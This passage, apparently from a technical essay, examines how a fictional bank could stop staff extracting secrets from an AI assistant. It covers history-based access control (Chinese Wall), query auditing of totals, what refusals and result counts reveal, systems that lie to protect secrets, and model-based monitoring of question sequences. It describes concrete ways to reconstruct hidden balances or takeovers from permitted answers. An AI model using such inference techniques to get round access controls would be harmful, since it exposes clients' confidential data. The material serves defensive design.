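About 60% of first disclosures came in turns 2 and 3, and more than a fifth came after turn 10. The researchers found no evidence of sustained accumulation, although the rate rose slightly towards the end. About 26% of requests for confirmation led to disclosure of the protected value, compared with less than 3% for every other type of turn.

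The researchers also checked whether anyone could reconstruct a secret from material that did not state it. They tested single channels, such as an agent's messages or its shared memory, then pairs of channels, then the combined views of two agents. A model flagged 550 possible reconstructions in 179,098 checks, but people reviewed them all and confirmed none.

This does not contradict the results of Patil and colleagues, because the two studies tested different behaviour. Here the dialogues followed a script, so no question depended on an earlier answer, and the adversary only watched. No check combined more than two channels or agents. Such a check would have missed the takeover example if the three facts had come from three different agents, because no two of the facts raise the trader's belief above 45%.

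For ordinary work, the study suggests that a bank should deal with direct disclosure first. A monitor that started only after a long conversation would miss most of these leaks, which happen in the opening turns. But the study gives little reassurance about a curious trader, who can choose each question based on the last answer and start a new conversation at any time.

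## Permissions that depend on what has already been answered

Northmere's gate treats the trader's tenth question like his first. A bank could instead record what each person has received and check that record before every reply. This is history-based access control, which *LLMAC* (Zisad and Hasan, 2026) lists alongside RBAC as an established model. In the paper's example, a system for marking homework lets a student review an assignment only if she did not write it, she has not reviewed it before, and it has fewer than three reviews. Her permission depends on what she and others have already done, so it cannot be decided from her role alone.

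Two history-based schemes are most directly relevant to protecting a bank's secrets. The Chinese Wall tracks which companies' files a person has opened. Query auditing checks each new question against all earlier answers before the system replies.

### The Chinese Wall

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) sets out rules for analysts at financial firms whose clients compete with one another. "Chinese wall" is an older term for an information barrier. In the model, each confidential file concerns one company, and all the files on a company form its "company dataset". The datasets of competing companies, such as oil companies, form a "conflict-of-interest class".

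A new analyst may start with any company. After that, the read rule lets her open a file only if she has already opened files on the same company, or has opened nothing in that company's class. If *H(u)* is the set of files that user *u* has ever opened, the rule for a new file *d* is

$$\text{permit}(u,d)\iff \text{for every } h\in H(u):\ \text{class}(h)\ne\text{class}(d)\ \text{ or }\ \text{company}(h)=\text{company}(d)$$

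Suppose Northmere applies this rule to its merger adviser, who asks the assistant about several fictional companies in turn:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calder Oil | Allow | She has opened nothing yet |
| Tarn Oil | Refuse | She has opened Calder, a rival |
| Marlow Stores, a retailer | Allow | She has opened nothing on retailers |
| Another retailer | Refuse | She has opened Marlow, a rival |
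| Calder Oil again | Allow | She has already opened Calder |

If she had started with Tarn, the gate would have refused her access to Calder instead. Nobody has to decide in advance which oil company she will work for, but she can't switch after her first choice.

Both the wall and the role check must allow a request. Brewer and Nash suggest basing the wall's classes on the business sectors in stock exchange listings. But the adviser must not learn what another team's client will bid for the same company, and rival bidders can come from different sectors. To prevent this, Northmere would need a class for each contest, containing everyone who might bid.

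The system must also keep a single record of what each person has accessed. Brewer and Nash warn that if it kept a separate record for each program a person used, she could open one company's files through one program and its rival's through another. A bank that gives its advisers a research agent and a drafting agent therefore needs both agents to use the same record, kept under the adviser's staff number.

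Retrieval makes the adviser's first choice of company less deliberate than it was in 1989. If she asks which oil companies plan to close refineries, the search may find passages about both Calder and Tarn. A gate that applied the read rule passage by passage would admit the higher-scoring one and block the other, so the company she could work for would depend on a similarity score. Requiring her to name the company before the search would be safer. The gate should then record every passage it gives the model, including those the reply does not mention, because the model may have used any of them.

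### What the wall does not catch

The wall is meant to prevent information flows that create a conflict of interest for an individual consultant (Sandhu, 1992, *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*). Inferences about a single company create no such conflict, so once the adviser has opened Calder's dataset, she may combine anything in it with anything else. The trader who worked out the Penhale takeover would also pass every check, because he opened no confidential files. The record covers only what people learn through the computer.

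Anonymised figures are another gap. Brewer and Nash let everyone read a separate dataset of "sanitized" information, which disguises the companies it describes so that analysts can compare companies across a sector. They assume the disguise works and leave aside the problem of inference. Suppose this dataset gives an average profit of $6 a barrel for two unnamed oil companies. If the adviser knows that the companies are Calder and Tarn, and that Calder makes $5, she can work out that Tarn makes $7.

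The model also puts each company in exactly one class and assumes that each file concerns one company. Marlow Stores might compete with Calder in selling petrol and buy that petrol from Tarn. The adviser could then open Marlow's file and read the prices in Tarn's supply contract. *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, a later chapter that generalises the scheme, reports that in 1989 Lin found a major flaw in the original proof.

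### Shared memory, summaries and search indexes

Brewer and Nash added a write rule because two people can together pass confidential information across the wall while each obeys the read rule. Suppose one adviser works for both Calder and Marlow, and a colleague works for both Tarn and Marlow. If the first adviser copies Calder's plans into Marlow's file, the colleague can read them there. The write rule therefore lets a person write to a company's file only if she may read that file and has no access to confidential material about any other company.

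An assistant with a shared memory can make the same copy without anyone intending it. After a conversation about Calder's plan to sell its supermarket filling stations, the software might save a note under "Marlow" and later retrieve it for the colleague. The same could happen through a stored summary of the conversation, a cache that reuses earlier answers to similar questions, or a search index of descriptions that a model wrote from several files at once.

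Each of these texts needs a label that reflects every source behind it. Sandhu's lecture slides, *The Chinese Wall Lattice*, note that the policy requires "some kind of dynamic labelling", since fixed labels cannot express restrictions that change as people read. A summary of Calder and Marlow files should be available only to someone who may read both. Nobody behind the wall may read both Calder and Tarn files, so the software should not create a summary that mixes the two.

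Taken literally, the write rule means that once the adviser has read files on both Calder and Marlow, she can't write to either company's dataset or to the sanitised one. A bank could instead apply the write rule to each conversation separately, so that a conversation that has fetched only Calder's files can save notes only to Calder's dataset. The read rule would still depend on her whole history. This arrangement would stop the software from moving information between companies, but the adviser could still type in what she remembered from another conversation.

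### Limiting the overlap between questions

A wall between companies does not protect totals, because a total combines many clients' records in one permitted answer. The relationship manager found the Leeds lawyer's balance by comparing the total for five clients with the total for four of those five. One possible defence is to limit how many clients any two of her questions may share.

*Secure Databases* analyses this defence for totals that each cover exactly *k* records, when no two questions may share more than *r*. To isolate one client, the manager has to make all the others cancel out, so each of them must appear in at least two questions. If her first question includes the target, it also includes *k* − 1 other clients, and each later question can repeat at most *r* of them. If she already knows *l* of the values, she does not need to cancel those. The general result is

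$$\text{questions needed}\ge 1+\frac{k-1-l}{r}$$

With groups of 100 and an overlap limit of 10, she needs at least 11 questions, or 6 if she already knows 50 of the balances.

Even the strictest useful limit, an overlap of one, does not make the task impossible in a large enough database. The paper gives a method that needs only 2*k* − 1 questions. For groups of three that is five questions, which work as follows on the Harbour Street clients:

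| Clients in the group | Total |
|---|---|
| B, C, D | £20m |
| E, F, G | £27m |
| A, B, E | £27m |
| A, C, F | £31m |
| A, D, G | £25m |

No two groups share more than one client. The last three totals add up to £83 million and include A, the lawyer, three times and each of the other six clients once. The first two totals add up to £47 million and include each of the same six clients once. The difference of £36 million is three times the lawyer's balance, so the balance is £12 million.

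An overlap limit can protect a small database completely, but mainly by refusing almost every question. If every group must have five of the branch's ten clients, and no two groups may share more than one client, the manager can ask only two different questions, because any third group would share at least two clients with one of the first two.

In a survey of database defences, Adam and Wortmann (1989) judge that the minimum number of questions is too low to be a practical obstacle at typical settings. They add that the rule prevents a database from giving figures for both a group and part of it, such as all borrowers and those in arrears. The rule also requires the system to compare each new question with every earlier one from the same person, and it does not stop colleagues from dividing the questions between them.

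### Auditing totals row by row

Limiting overlap is a crude substitute for checking whether the answers determine anyone's balance, which query auditing does directly. Auditing represents each question as a row with one column per client, containing a 1 if the client is in the group and a 0 if not.

Suppose the manager asks for the total held by clients A, B and C, and gets £27 million. She then asks for the total held by A, B, C and D. Before answering, the auditing software subtracts the first row from the second:

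| Question | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C, already answered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A + B + C + D, new | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row has a single 1, so the two answers together would reveal D's balance. (The new total is £32 million, which would leave £5 million for D.) The software refuses the second question. If she had asked the questions in the opposite order, it would have answered the one about four clients and refused the one about three.

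Comparing questions in pairs is not enough. The totals for A and B, A and C, and B and C are each harmless, and no two of them isolate a client. But adding the first two and subtracting the third gives twice A's balance. The software has to consider every way of adding and subtracting multiples of the rows, which it can do with the standard method for solving simultaneous equations:

1. It subtracts multiples of the stored rows from the new row until nothing more cancels. If only zeros remain, the manager could already have calculated the answer, so it is safe to give.
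2. Otherwise, it provisionally adds what remains to the stored rows and simplifies them all as far as possible.
3. If any row now has only one entry that is not zero, it refuses the question and restores the old rows.
4. If not, it answers the question and keeps the simplified rows.

Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, showed how to store the history of answered questions in a fixed amount of space. They keep it as a table that never needs more rows than there are clients, however many questions someone asks, because any further question would only repeat what the rows already contain. Their system, Audit Expert, decides whether to answer by checking which clients each question covers. It does not use the balances, so its refusals disclose nothing about them, whereas refusals by some other auditing systems do.

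An auditor can also account for what someone knows from other sources. In the Lantern case, Northmere could add a row for each of the manager's own four restaurant clients, since she is allowed to open their records. The auditor would ignore these rows and look for rows that isolate any other client. The branch total would then isolate the Lantern, so the auditor would refuse it.

Refusing her the total protects the Lantern's debt, but it withholds a figure that her role entitles her to see. Rewording the question would not help, because two of the bank's own rules conflict. Northmere must either refuse her the total or accept that she can work out the Lantern's debt.

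The auditor assumes that the questioner knows exactly who is in each group. Adam and Wortmann report that questioners rarely know this in most applications, so auditing may be stricter than necessary. The assumption is more reasonable at a small branch, where staff know the clients.

The audit also checks only for exact disclosure. Suppose the manager asks for the total overdue debt of five clients, and the answer is zero. Overdue debt can't be negative, so none of the five has any. The row contains five ones, and the auditor would have allowed the question.

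A stricter auditor could refuse any answer that would narrow someone's balance to a small range. It would have to calculate the highest and lowest balances each client could have, given all the answers. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* treats this as a linear programming problem, a standard kind of optimisation. According to the paper, existing methods take a lot of time and storage.

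### When auditing takes too long

For each new question, Audit Expert needs time proportional, at worst, to the square of the number of clients. With 1,000 clients, that is roughly a million steps, which a modern computer can do almost instantly. With a million clients, it is a trillion steps, and the stored table can have up to a trillion entries for each employee.

Restricting the questions can reduce the computation needed to audit them. Adam and Wortmann describe a faster method for totals over continuous ranges, such as all clients between two ages. Its time per question grows only in proportion to the number of clients, as long as there are fewer questions than clients. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* finds that Audit Expert can handle large databases if it checks a fixed set of questions in advance. Northmere could audit its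 standard reports this way, but not the unplanned questions that staff put to an assistant.

Yes-or-no secrets are harder to audit. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with three answers. Applied to four borrowers, P, Q, R and S, it might concern who is behind on repayments:

| Group | Number behind |
|---|---|
| P, Q, S | 1 |
| Q, R | 1 |
| P, R | 1 |

The three counts reveal whether each of the four borrowers is behind, but the row check finds no problem because it allows the unknowns to be any numbers. Many solutions then fit, such as one half each for P, Q and R and zero for S. But a borrower is either behind or not. If R were up to date, P and Q would both have to be behind, which would make two in the first group, where the count is one. So R is behind, P and Q are not, and S must be behind.

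Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that deciding whether such counts reveal anyone's secret is coNP-complete, a result that Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) state in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*. No known method is therefore fast in every case, and one that was would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. Trying every possibility for 30 clients takes over a billion combinations, and each additional client doubles the number. Many real cases may be much easier, but a bank could not promise that the assistant would always reply in a reasonable time.

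Jonsson and Krokhin worked out which types of question can be audited efficiently when the secret has a limited number of possible values. They showed that auditing any other type is coNP-complete, assuming a conjecture that was then unproven. They also studied whether answers narrow a secret to a few values, since a bank may not consider someone's credit grade safe if only two grades remain possible.

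An auditor can save time by using a test that rejects some safe questions along with the unsafe ones. Shmatikov describes one that looks for pairs of clients who have opposite values and appear in exactly the same questions. If R is behind, T is not, and every group contains both or neither, swapping them would leave all the answers unchanged, so no one can tell from the answers which of them is behind. If every client has such a partner, no secret has leaked. The auditor has to consult the secret values to apply this test, so its refusals may reveal something about them.

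The auditor's choice of which questions to answer also matters, because allowing one harmless total may force it to refuse several more useful ones later. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that giving users as much information as possible without exposing anyone is NP-complete, so here too no known method is fast in every case.

Text-to-SQL can produce queries that are more complicated than totals, because they can join tables and return individual columns. *Auditing SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2008) considers a situation like a bank's, in which an auditor has a log of answered queries and a description of data that should have stayed confidential, and must decide whether the queries, taken together, are suspicious. In an earlier version, Motwani and colleagues (2007) defined two tests. The more desirable one is NP-hard, but they found an efficient algorithm for the other. Such a test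 could help Northmere review a month of queries, but only after the manager had received her answers.

### Why documents have no exact test

The row method works because the columns list every possible secret and each answer is an exact equation, so algebra can find everything that follows from the answers. A collection of memos has no complete list of the facts it contains, and no fixed procedure can determine everything a reader might conclude from the memos.

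Auditing the Leeds totals meant checking whether the answers determined one number. To audit the questions that gave the trader evidence of the Penhale takeover, Northmere would have to estimate how confident he had become and decide how much confidence was too much. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about both the estimate and the limit.

The number of combinations adds to the difficulty. Someone who has read 40 documents can draw on over a trillion different sets of them. A balance table has as many combinations, and the row method covers them all without examining each one, but no comparable shortcut is known for the meaning of text.

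Adam and Wortmann describe an ambitious framework from the early 1980s that included a record of what each group of users knew, both from earlier answers and from other sources. As far as Adam and Wortmann knew, nobody had built it as a complete working system, even for statistical databases.

A bank can still enforce a rule about a combination identified in advance. If Northmere knows that the notice about Project Heron and the expenses entry linking Heron to Penhale are revealing together, it can treat them like files on rival companies, so that anyone who opens one may not open the other. If three documents are dangerous only as a set, the gate can release any two and withhold the third. These rules are exact and easy to check, but they cover only the listed combinations. If another document paraphrases the expenses entry, someone has to notice and label it too. Some developers use language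 models to look for unlisted combinations, but the models' judgements can be wrong.

### How long to keep the history

The Chinese Wall record has no expiry date. It covers every file that a person "has, or has had" access to, so the adviser who opened Calder's file still could not open Tarn's ten years later, although most secrets do not last that long. Northmere could remove an entry when the deal becomes public or its compliance staff decide the information is out of date. A fixed time limit would be simpler, but a slow deal might outlast it.

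For totals, deleting the history lets the manager get around the audit. If Northmere kept rows for only 90 days, she could ask for the total of A, B and C in January and the total of A, B, C and D in May, then subtract the first from the second to get D's balance. The result would be exact if the balances of A, B and C had not changed, and close if they had changed only a little.

To audit queries, the bank only needs to record which clients each question covered, not the answers. The software should store the list of clients instead of the question's wording, because "clients under 50" may describe a different group next month. The bank may still want to keep the full conversation for other reviews.

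Suppose a sixth client joins the five in Leeds. If the auditor treats the first five balances as unchanged, it must refuse the new Leeds total, because subtracting the old total would reveal the newcomer's balance. If it treats every balance as a new unknown each week, the first five balances don't cancel in that subtraction, and it misses the leak. Adam and Wortmann describe a proposal to hold back additions and removals until at least two are waiting in the same group. That would make the newcomer's balance harder to isolate, but the bank's totals would be out of date in the meantime.

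### When someone changes role

Brewer and Nash use the example of a colleague who falls ill. Suppose this happens to Tarn's adviser, and Northmere's managers want the adviser who opened Calder's file to take over. The replacement has the right role, and updating the list of assignments would take a minute. Only her history shows that she must not have Tarn's files. Brewer and Nash argued that Bell-LaPadula, a military model that assigns people and files fixed security labels, could not handle this case because it did not record what someone had already read.

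A permanent move raises the same problem. If the merger adviser becomes a trader, RBAC removes her access to deal files, but she still remembers what was in them. A history of answers attached to her old role would stop applying to her when it was most needed, so Northmere should attach it to her staff number.

A new role can also make an old answer revealing. Suppose the relationship manager has learned that clients A and B together hold £18 million, and then takes over B's account. B's record shows £6 million, so she now knows that A has £12 million. An auditor that covered records as well as totals would refuse to show her B's balance, which would prevent her from doing her job. Northmere cannot take back the earlier total, so it would have to accept the leak or assign B to another manager.

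### When early questions block later work

People can lose access under a history-based rule because of questions that seemed harmless when they asked them. An adviser who opened Calder's file out of curiosity on her first day could never work for Tarn. The restrictions also affect staffing. Brewer and Nash proved that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class, and it may need more. In their example, five analysts each cover a different car maker, but all five have also chosen the same oil company, so nobody can cover its rival.

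If a manager casually asks for the total for A, B and C, the system may have to refuse her the total for A, B, C and D when she needs it for a report a month later, because subtracting one from the other would reveal D's figure. Keeping a single history for the whole bank would catch colleagues who pool their answers, but it would make this problem much worse. Any employee's question could then prevent everyone else from getting a useful total, and a malicious employee could do this deliberately.

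Northmere could reduce the problem by deciding in advance which regular reports matter most, checking them as a set, and entering their rows in the history before anyone asks a question. The auditor would then always allow those reports, as long as the underlying groups stayed the same, and refuse any other question that would be revealing in combination with them. Staff would not get answers to some unplanned questions, including a few about reports they had never read. For the Chinese Wall, the equivalent is to assign advisers to companies in advance, which gives up the free choice that Brewer and Nash considered an essential part of the policy.

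## What a refusal reveals

Gates and auditors protect restricted facts by refusing requests, but someone who works out the reason for a refusal may learn the fact itself. US regulators dealt with this problem in their rules on suspicious activity reports (SARs) long before banks had AI assistants.

### Who may know about a SAR

US banks must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, usually within 30 days of detecting them. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR) forbids a bank and its employees to disclose a SAR or anything else that would show one exists. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, explained in *SAR Confidentiality Reminder for Internal and External Counsel of Financial Institutions* (2012) that a leak could tip off suspects and endanger the people who file reports. The maximum criminal penalty for unlawful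 disclosure at the time was a $250,000 fine and five years in prison.

A US bank may share SARs within its own corporate structure, but only for purposes consistent with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. FinCEN suggests that banks limit access to people who need to know and log each use. Seniority alone does not justify access to a SAR. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, requires managers to tell the board or a board committee about every SAR. But according to LegalFix, if the suspect is a director or executive officer, a national bank must tell only the directors who are not suspects.

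The equivalent offence in the UK is called tipping off. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, staff at regulated businesses such as banks must not disclose that someone has reported suspected money laundering, or that an investigation is under way or being considered, if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA “tipping off” offence* describes a 2026 appeal by a solicitor who had told a client that fraud investigators were examining a property purchase. The court held that it did not matter that the client may already have known about a wider investigation. Prosecutors also had to prove only that the disclosure was likely to cause harm. The law firm adds that the offence requires no intent or recklessness. The Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation*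 is more lenient on one point, because it treats disclosing a report as an offence only if the person knows or suspects that this is likely to prejudice an investigation.

Another section of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* exempts disclosures to a colleague in the same firm. Northmere's ban on telling relationship managers about SARs is therefore stricter than this offence requires, but it makes managers less likely to reveal something to a client by accident.

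### "You are not authorised to see this client's report"

Suppose the relationship manager asks the assistant for SARs on five of her clients. For four of them it replies "No reports found". For the fifth it replies "You are not authorised to see this client's report". The gate kept the report from her, but the reply revealed that it exists, which is the fact Northmere most wanted to protect.

FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) gives the example of a lawsuit in which someone demands a bank's documents on companies A, B and C. The bank has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) only on A. If it hands over the documents on B and C but declines to confirm or deny anything about A, it may reveal that the SAR exists. FinCEN therefore tells banks to keep the absence of a SAR confidential too.

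FinCEN is much less strict about what people deduce from ordinary records. Its *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four other US agencies, allows banks to discuss the dates, amounts and parties of suspicious transactions, even if a well-informed person could deduce from those facts that the bank had probably filed a SAR. A bank may also tell a customer that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud.

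Northmere should therefore keep an account statement available to the manager when the investigator uses it as evidence for a SAR. If the gate began to withhold the statement then, the manager could learn of the SAR from its disappearance. The gate should, however, withhold from her any record that mentions an earlier SAR. FinCEN also favours secrecy, where appropriate, for material that a bank prepares while deciding whether to file, even if it never files. If Northmere withheld only the notes that led to a SAR, anyone who could read the other notes would know that those cases had ended without one.

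### Learning three balances from one refusal

Query auditing can leak in the same way. Shmatikov gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. Suppose the manager has learned that three clients hold £15 million between them. She then asks for the largest balance. The auditor looks at the balances and refuses only if the answer would reveal what one of the clients holds.

The largest balance cannot be below £5 million, because three smaller balances would add up to less than £15 million. If it is above £5 million, the manager does not learn which client holds it, so the auditor answers. If it is exactly £5 million, all three clients must hold £5 million, so the auditor refuses, and the manager can work out all three balances from the refusal.

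Refusals can also reveal information in combination with later answers. Suppose every balance is between zero and £100 million, and the auditor must stop anyone from narrowing a balance to a range of £1 million or less. The manager asks for the total held by clients A and B, and the auditor refuses. The manager can work out that the total is at most £1 million or at least £199 million, because any other total would leave a wider range for each balance. So either both clients hold almost nothing or both hold almost £100 million.

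She then asks for the total held by B and C. The auditor does not take the refused question into account, so it detects no risk and answers £50 million. B therefore cannot hold almost £100 million, which means that A and B each hold at most £1 million and C holds between £49 million and £50 million.

### Refusing without looking at the balances

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a way to keep refusals from leaking information. An auditor is simulatable if the questioner could predict each refusal from the questions and answers she already has, so the refusal gives her no new information about the data.

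One way to build such an auditor is to consider every set of balances *x* that fits the earlier answers, instead of only the true one:

$$\text{refuse}(q)\iff \text{for some possible } x,\ \text{the answer } q(x)\text{ would reveal a balance}$$

Once the manager knows the £15 million total, this auditor always refuses to give her the largest balance, because all three balances could be £5 million. It would refuse even if the true balances were £2 million, £4 million and £9 million, when the answer would be safe.

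This can make an auditor far less useful. If the balances are whole millions, 136 combinations add up to £15 million. The original auditor refuses in one of them, while the simulatable auditor refuses in all 136. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an alternative in which the auditor calculates what each refusal reveals and takes it into account in later decisions. In the example with A, B and C, such an auditor would have detected the danger in the second question.

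The row-by-row audit of totals is already simulatable, because it never uses the balances. But this holds only as long as the history contains only the manager's own questions. If Northmere kept one history for the whole bank, she would learn from an unexpected refusal that a colleague had asked about some of the same clients. If few people other than investigators ask about those clients, the refusal could be a clue to an investigation.

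A rule against a listed combination has a similar weakness. Suppose the trader has read the notice about Project Heron, and the gate then refuses him an expenses entry for Penhale that his colleagues can open. He can guess from the refusal that Penhale and Heron are connected. Northmere could avoid this by closing the entry to all traders from the start, but that would withhold it from many people who would never have made the connection.

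### Refusing, lying or both

Researchers have studied a more general version of the problem, called controlled query evaluation. The system has a list of secrets and a record of everything it has told the user. Before each reply, it checks whether the reply and the record together would logically imply a secret. If so, it can refuse, give a false answer, or combine the two approaches.

*Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets* (Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet, 1983) shows that if the user knows which facts are secret, the system must refuse a yes-or-no question whenever either answer would reveal a secret, even if the true answer would not reveal one. For the same reason, FinCEN says banks should keep it confidential when no suspicious activity report (SAR) has been filed. If banks disclosed that there was no SAR, a refusal to answer would reveal that there was one.

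Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Foundations of Secure Deductive Databases*, studied systems that lie to protect secrets. Suppose Northmere is advising on a bid for Penhale, and its list of secrets includes any bid for Penhale or Marlow Stores. The trader asks whether the bank is advising on a bid for either company, and the system truthfully answers "yes", which names neither. If it then falsely denies a bid for Penhale, he will conclude that the target is Marlow. If he asks about Marlow, "yes" would confirm something on the list, and "no" would contradict the earlier answers. A system that can lie but not refuse must therefore falsely answer "no" to the first question.

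Biskup and Bonatti (2004), in *Controlled query evaluation for enforcing confidentiality in complete information systems*, combined the two methods. Their system lies if the truth would reveal a secret and the lie would not, and refuses if both would. The three methods handle the trader's questions as follows:

| Trader's questions | Refusals only | Lies only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a bid for Penhale or Marlow? | Yes | No (false) | Yes |
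| Then, is there a bid for Penhale? | Refuse | No (false) | Refuse |
| Is there a bid for Penhale? (asked with no earlier question) | Refuse | No (false) | No (false) |

These methods only prevent users from deducing a secret with logical certainty. In the first two rows, a trader who gets a "yes" and then a refusal has narrowed the target to two companies, which may be enough to trade on. The methods also need facts and secrets to be written in a formal language that a computer can reason about, and a bank's memos are not written that way.

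### Whether a bank could let its assistant lie

An assistant that lies protects a bank little more than one that refuses to answer. If the trader knows that the assistant always denies takeovers, he learns no more from a denial than from a refusal. If he doesn't know this, he may act on a false answer, and so may colleagues who weren't trying to learn the secret. A manager might copy the answer into a credit application, and from there it could reach the bank's accounts or a regulator.

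The system would also have to keep each lie consistent for as long as anyone might ask about the subject. If the merger adviser and the trader compared the answers they had received, the contradiction would expose the secret. Once staff knew that the assistant sometimes lied, they would have reason to doubt all its other answers.

US banks have a further reason not to lie about suspicious activity reports (SARs). Federal regulations (eCFR) require a bank that receives an improper request for a SAR to decline it, cite the law and notify FinCEN, and falsely stating that no report exists does not count as declining.

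A bank can use deliberately inaccurate figures if it discloses the inaccuracy. A manager who receives a total with added noise can learn how large the error is likely to be and decide whether the figure is accurate enough. She could not do this with a false answer presented as true. For ordinary work, a bank should therefore rule out lies and design refusals that reveal as little as possible.

### One reply for "denied" and "not found"

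When the gate has withheld everything relevant, or when nothing relevant exists, the assistant can reply, "I found nothing on this in the material available to you." This is true in both cases, so the assistant avoids lying without revealing whether material was withheld. Ordinary software should supply the sentence, because a model that writes its own may word the two cases differently.

Thornton and colleagues note that when their gate denies access to a document, the system can either withhold the document silently or also give the model the reason. Omitting the reason is safer because the model cannot repeat what it never received. The reason should go in a log that only authorised reviewers can read.

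A model's refusal also does not prove that the restricted text stayed out of the conversation. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) includes a case in which a model's search retrieved privileged legal files although the model refused in its reply. In a finance example, Llama 3.1 70B warned a user against looking at client details without authorisation, but mentioned that the tool had an option to include sensitive information. If the gate acts before the search returns any text, the search cannot expose the files. To keep the model from revealing a restricted option, the bank should not describe that option to the model when the user is not allowed to use it.

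A broken search needs a different message. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a specification for networks of software agents, forbids systems from reporting an index failure as an empty result. The error log may record the cause, while the public reply contains only what the recipient needs to respond. At Northmere, the assistant could reply, "Search is not working, please try again later." It should give the same reply whether or not the question concerns restricted material.

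Identical replies make testing harder because a tester cannot tell from the reply why a secret stayed hidden. *MemArena* (2026), a test of personal assistants with long memories, found that systems that seemed to protect secrets had mostly lost them or failed to find them. In an audit of one search method, the conversation containing the secret was outside the top ten results for 76.7% of 73 questions. A bank that counted only leaks could mistake poor search for working access controls, and secrets could start to leak when it improved the search.

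### Source lists, counts and response times

An assistant can reveal that a hidden document exists without mentioning it. If it numbers its sources 1, 2 and 4, the reader knows the system removed the third. "Showing 9 of 12 results" reveals that three were withheld. An unnumbered list can also leak information if its length changes. Suppose Northmere's search always picks the five best passages and the gate then drops any that are restricted. A manager who gets three passages knows the gate withheld two. She can find out which subject they concern by changing her question one word at a time.

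Response time can reveal the same information. If the assistant takes 1.2 seconds when nothing matches and 1.5 seconds when the gate discards something, a user could notice the difference over many attempts. Northmere could delay every such reply to a fixed time, but that time would have to be long enough for the slowest case.

It is more reliable to leave restricted documents out of the search altogether. The search then picks the best five passages from those the manager may read, so the list has no gaps and the gate has nothing to discard. If *D* is the full collection and *D(u)* is the part that user *u* may open, the bank wants

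$$\text{reply}(q,D)=\text{reply}(q,D(u))$$

where "reply" includes the text, the sources, any counts and the time taken. Northmere can test this on two copies of the assistant, one with the restricted documents and one without. Language models vary their wording, so testers would have to ask each question many times and look for consistent differences. The equation does not apply to branch totals, which include restricted records on purpose.

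### A separate way to request access

Some employees who get an empty reply will have a good reason to see more. Models also refuse permitted requests by mistake, and labels can be wrong. Northmere therefore needs a way for employees to request access without going through the assistant. The link to it should appear under every reply, because a link shown only after a denial would reveal the denial.

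The form should ask what the employee is working on, not which document she wants, since she may not know whether one exists. Someone with access to the restricted material can then decide what to share. The employee should get the same response whether that person finds nothing or finds something she isn't allowed to see. For SARs, Northmere could leave it to the investigator to contact anyone whose help he needs.

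### When silence misleads honest staff

The main objection to silent withholding is that an employee may take an incomplete answer for a complete one. Suppose the manager asks the assistant whether there is any reason not to increase a restaurant chain's overdraft. The gate withholds a memo about the chain's looming insolvency, and the assistant finds no concerns in the remaining documents. She recommends the increase, and the bank loses the money. An explicit refusal would at least have made her ask someone.

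For most documents, Northmere can give that explicit refusal. Every borrower has a credit file, so "You may not open this client's credit file" reveals nothing if the assistant gives the same reply for every client outside the manager's book. The assistant can also refuse all her questions about SARs by saying her role does not cover them, as long as it gives the same answer for clients who have no SAR. Silence is necessary only when a document's existence is secret, as with the insolvency memo. Northmere could record on the document's label that its existence is secret.

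The assistant can also make the limits of its search clear by saying "I found no concerns in the documents available to you" instead of "There are no concerns," which may be false. Showing the same warning under every answer would not reveal whether anything was withheld, but people tend to stop reading a notice they see many times a day.

Keeping a SAR secret from the manager need not hide the client's risk from her. She may see the transactions on her own client's account, including the ones that worried the investigator, so she can judge the client on much of the same evidence without learning that anyone filed a report.

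The manager would not have learned about the insolvency from any of this. For decisions that depend on hidden information, the bank needs someone with wider access, such as a senior credit officer, to give final approval. If the officer rejects the overdraft without explanation, the manager may still suspect that something is wrong. But credit officers turn down loans for many reasons, so she would learn less from the rejection than from a message that she was not allowed to read the insolvency memo.

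## Monitoring conversations for suspicious sequences

Exact auditing works for totals over a table of clients, but no comparable test exists for memos and calendars. A bank can instead have a language model read an employee's earlier questions and judge whether one more answer would give too much away. Such a model makes mistakes, and the staff of a large bank hold so many conversations that even a small error rate produces many of them.

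### One message or the whole history

"How much has the branch lent to restaurants?" is a harmless question from most relationship managers. From one who has just asked what her own four restaurant clients owe, it gives away the Lantern's debt. The words are the same, so a filter that reads only the current message has to treat both managers alike. If it answers with probability *p*, then

$$P(\text{honest manager gets the total})=P(\text{Lantern's debt leaks})=p$$

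The filter can rule out the leak only by setting *p* to zero, which means refusing everyone.

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any message that is useful to answer in one conversation and completes a leak in another. It also proves that reading a fixed number of recent messages is not enough in general, because the message that matters may be older. A running record that the system updates after every exchange can work under certain assumptions, but it must always distinguish histories in which the next answer is safe from those in which it is not. The theory treats cooperating employees as a single questioner, so the record would have to cover them all.

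An exact record of what someone has asked may have to distinguish exponentially many situations. It can still take little storage, since 30 yes-or-no facts have over a billion combinations but fit in 30 bits. However, a bank that keeps only a short summary of each person's history and discards the log may lose the detail that makes a later question dangerous.

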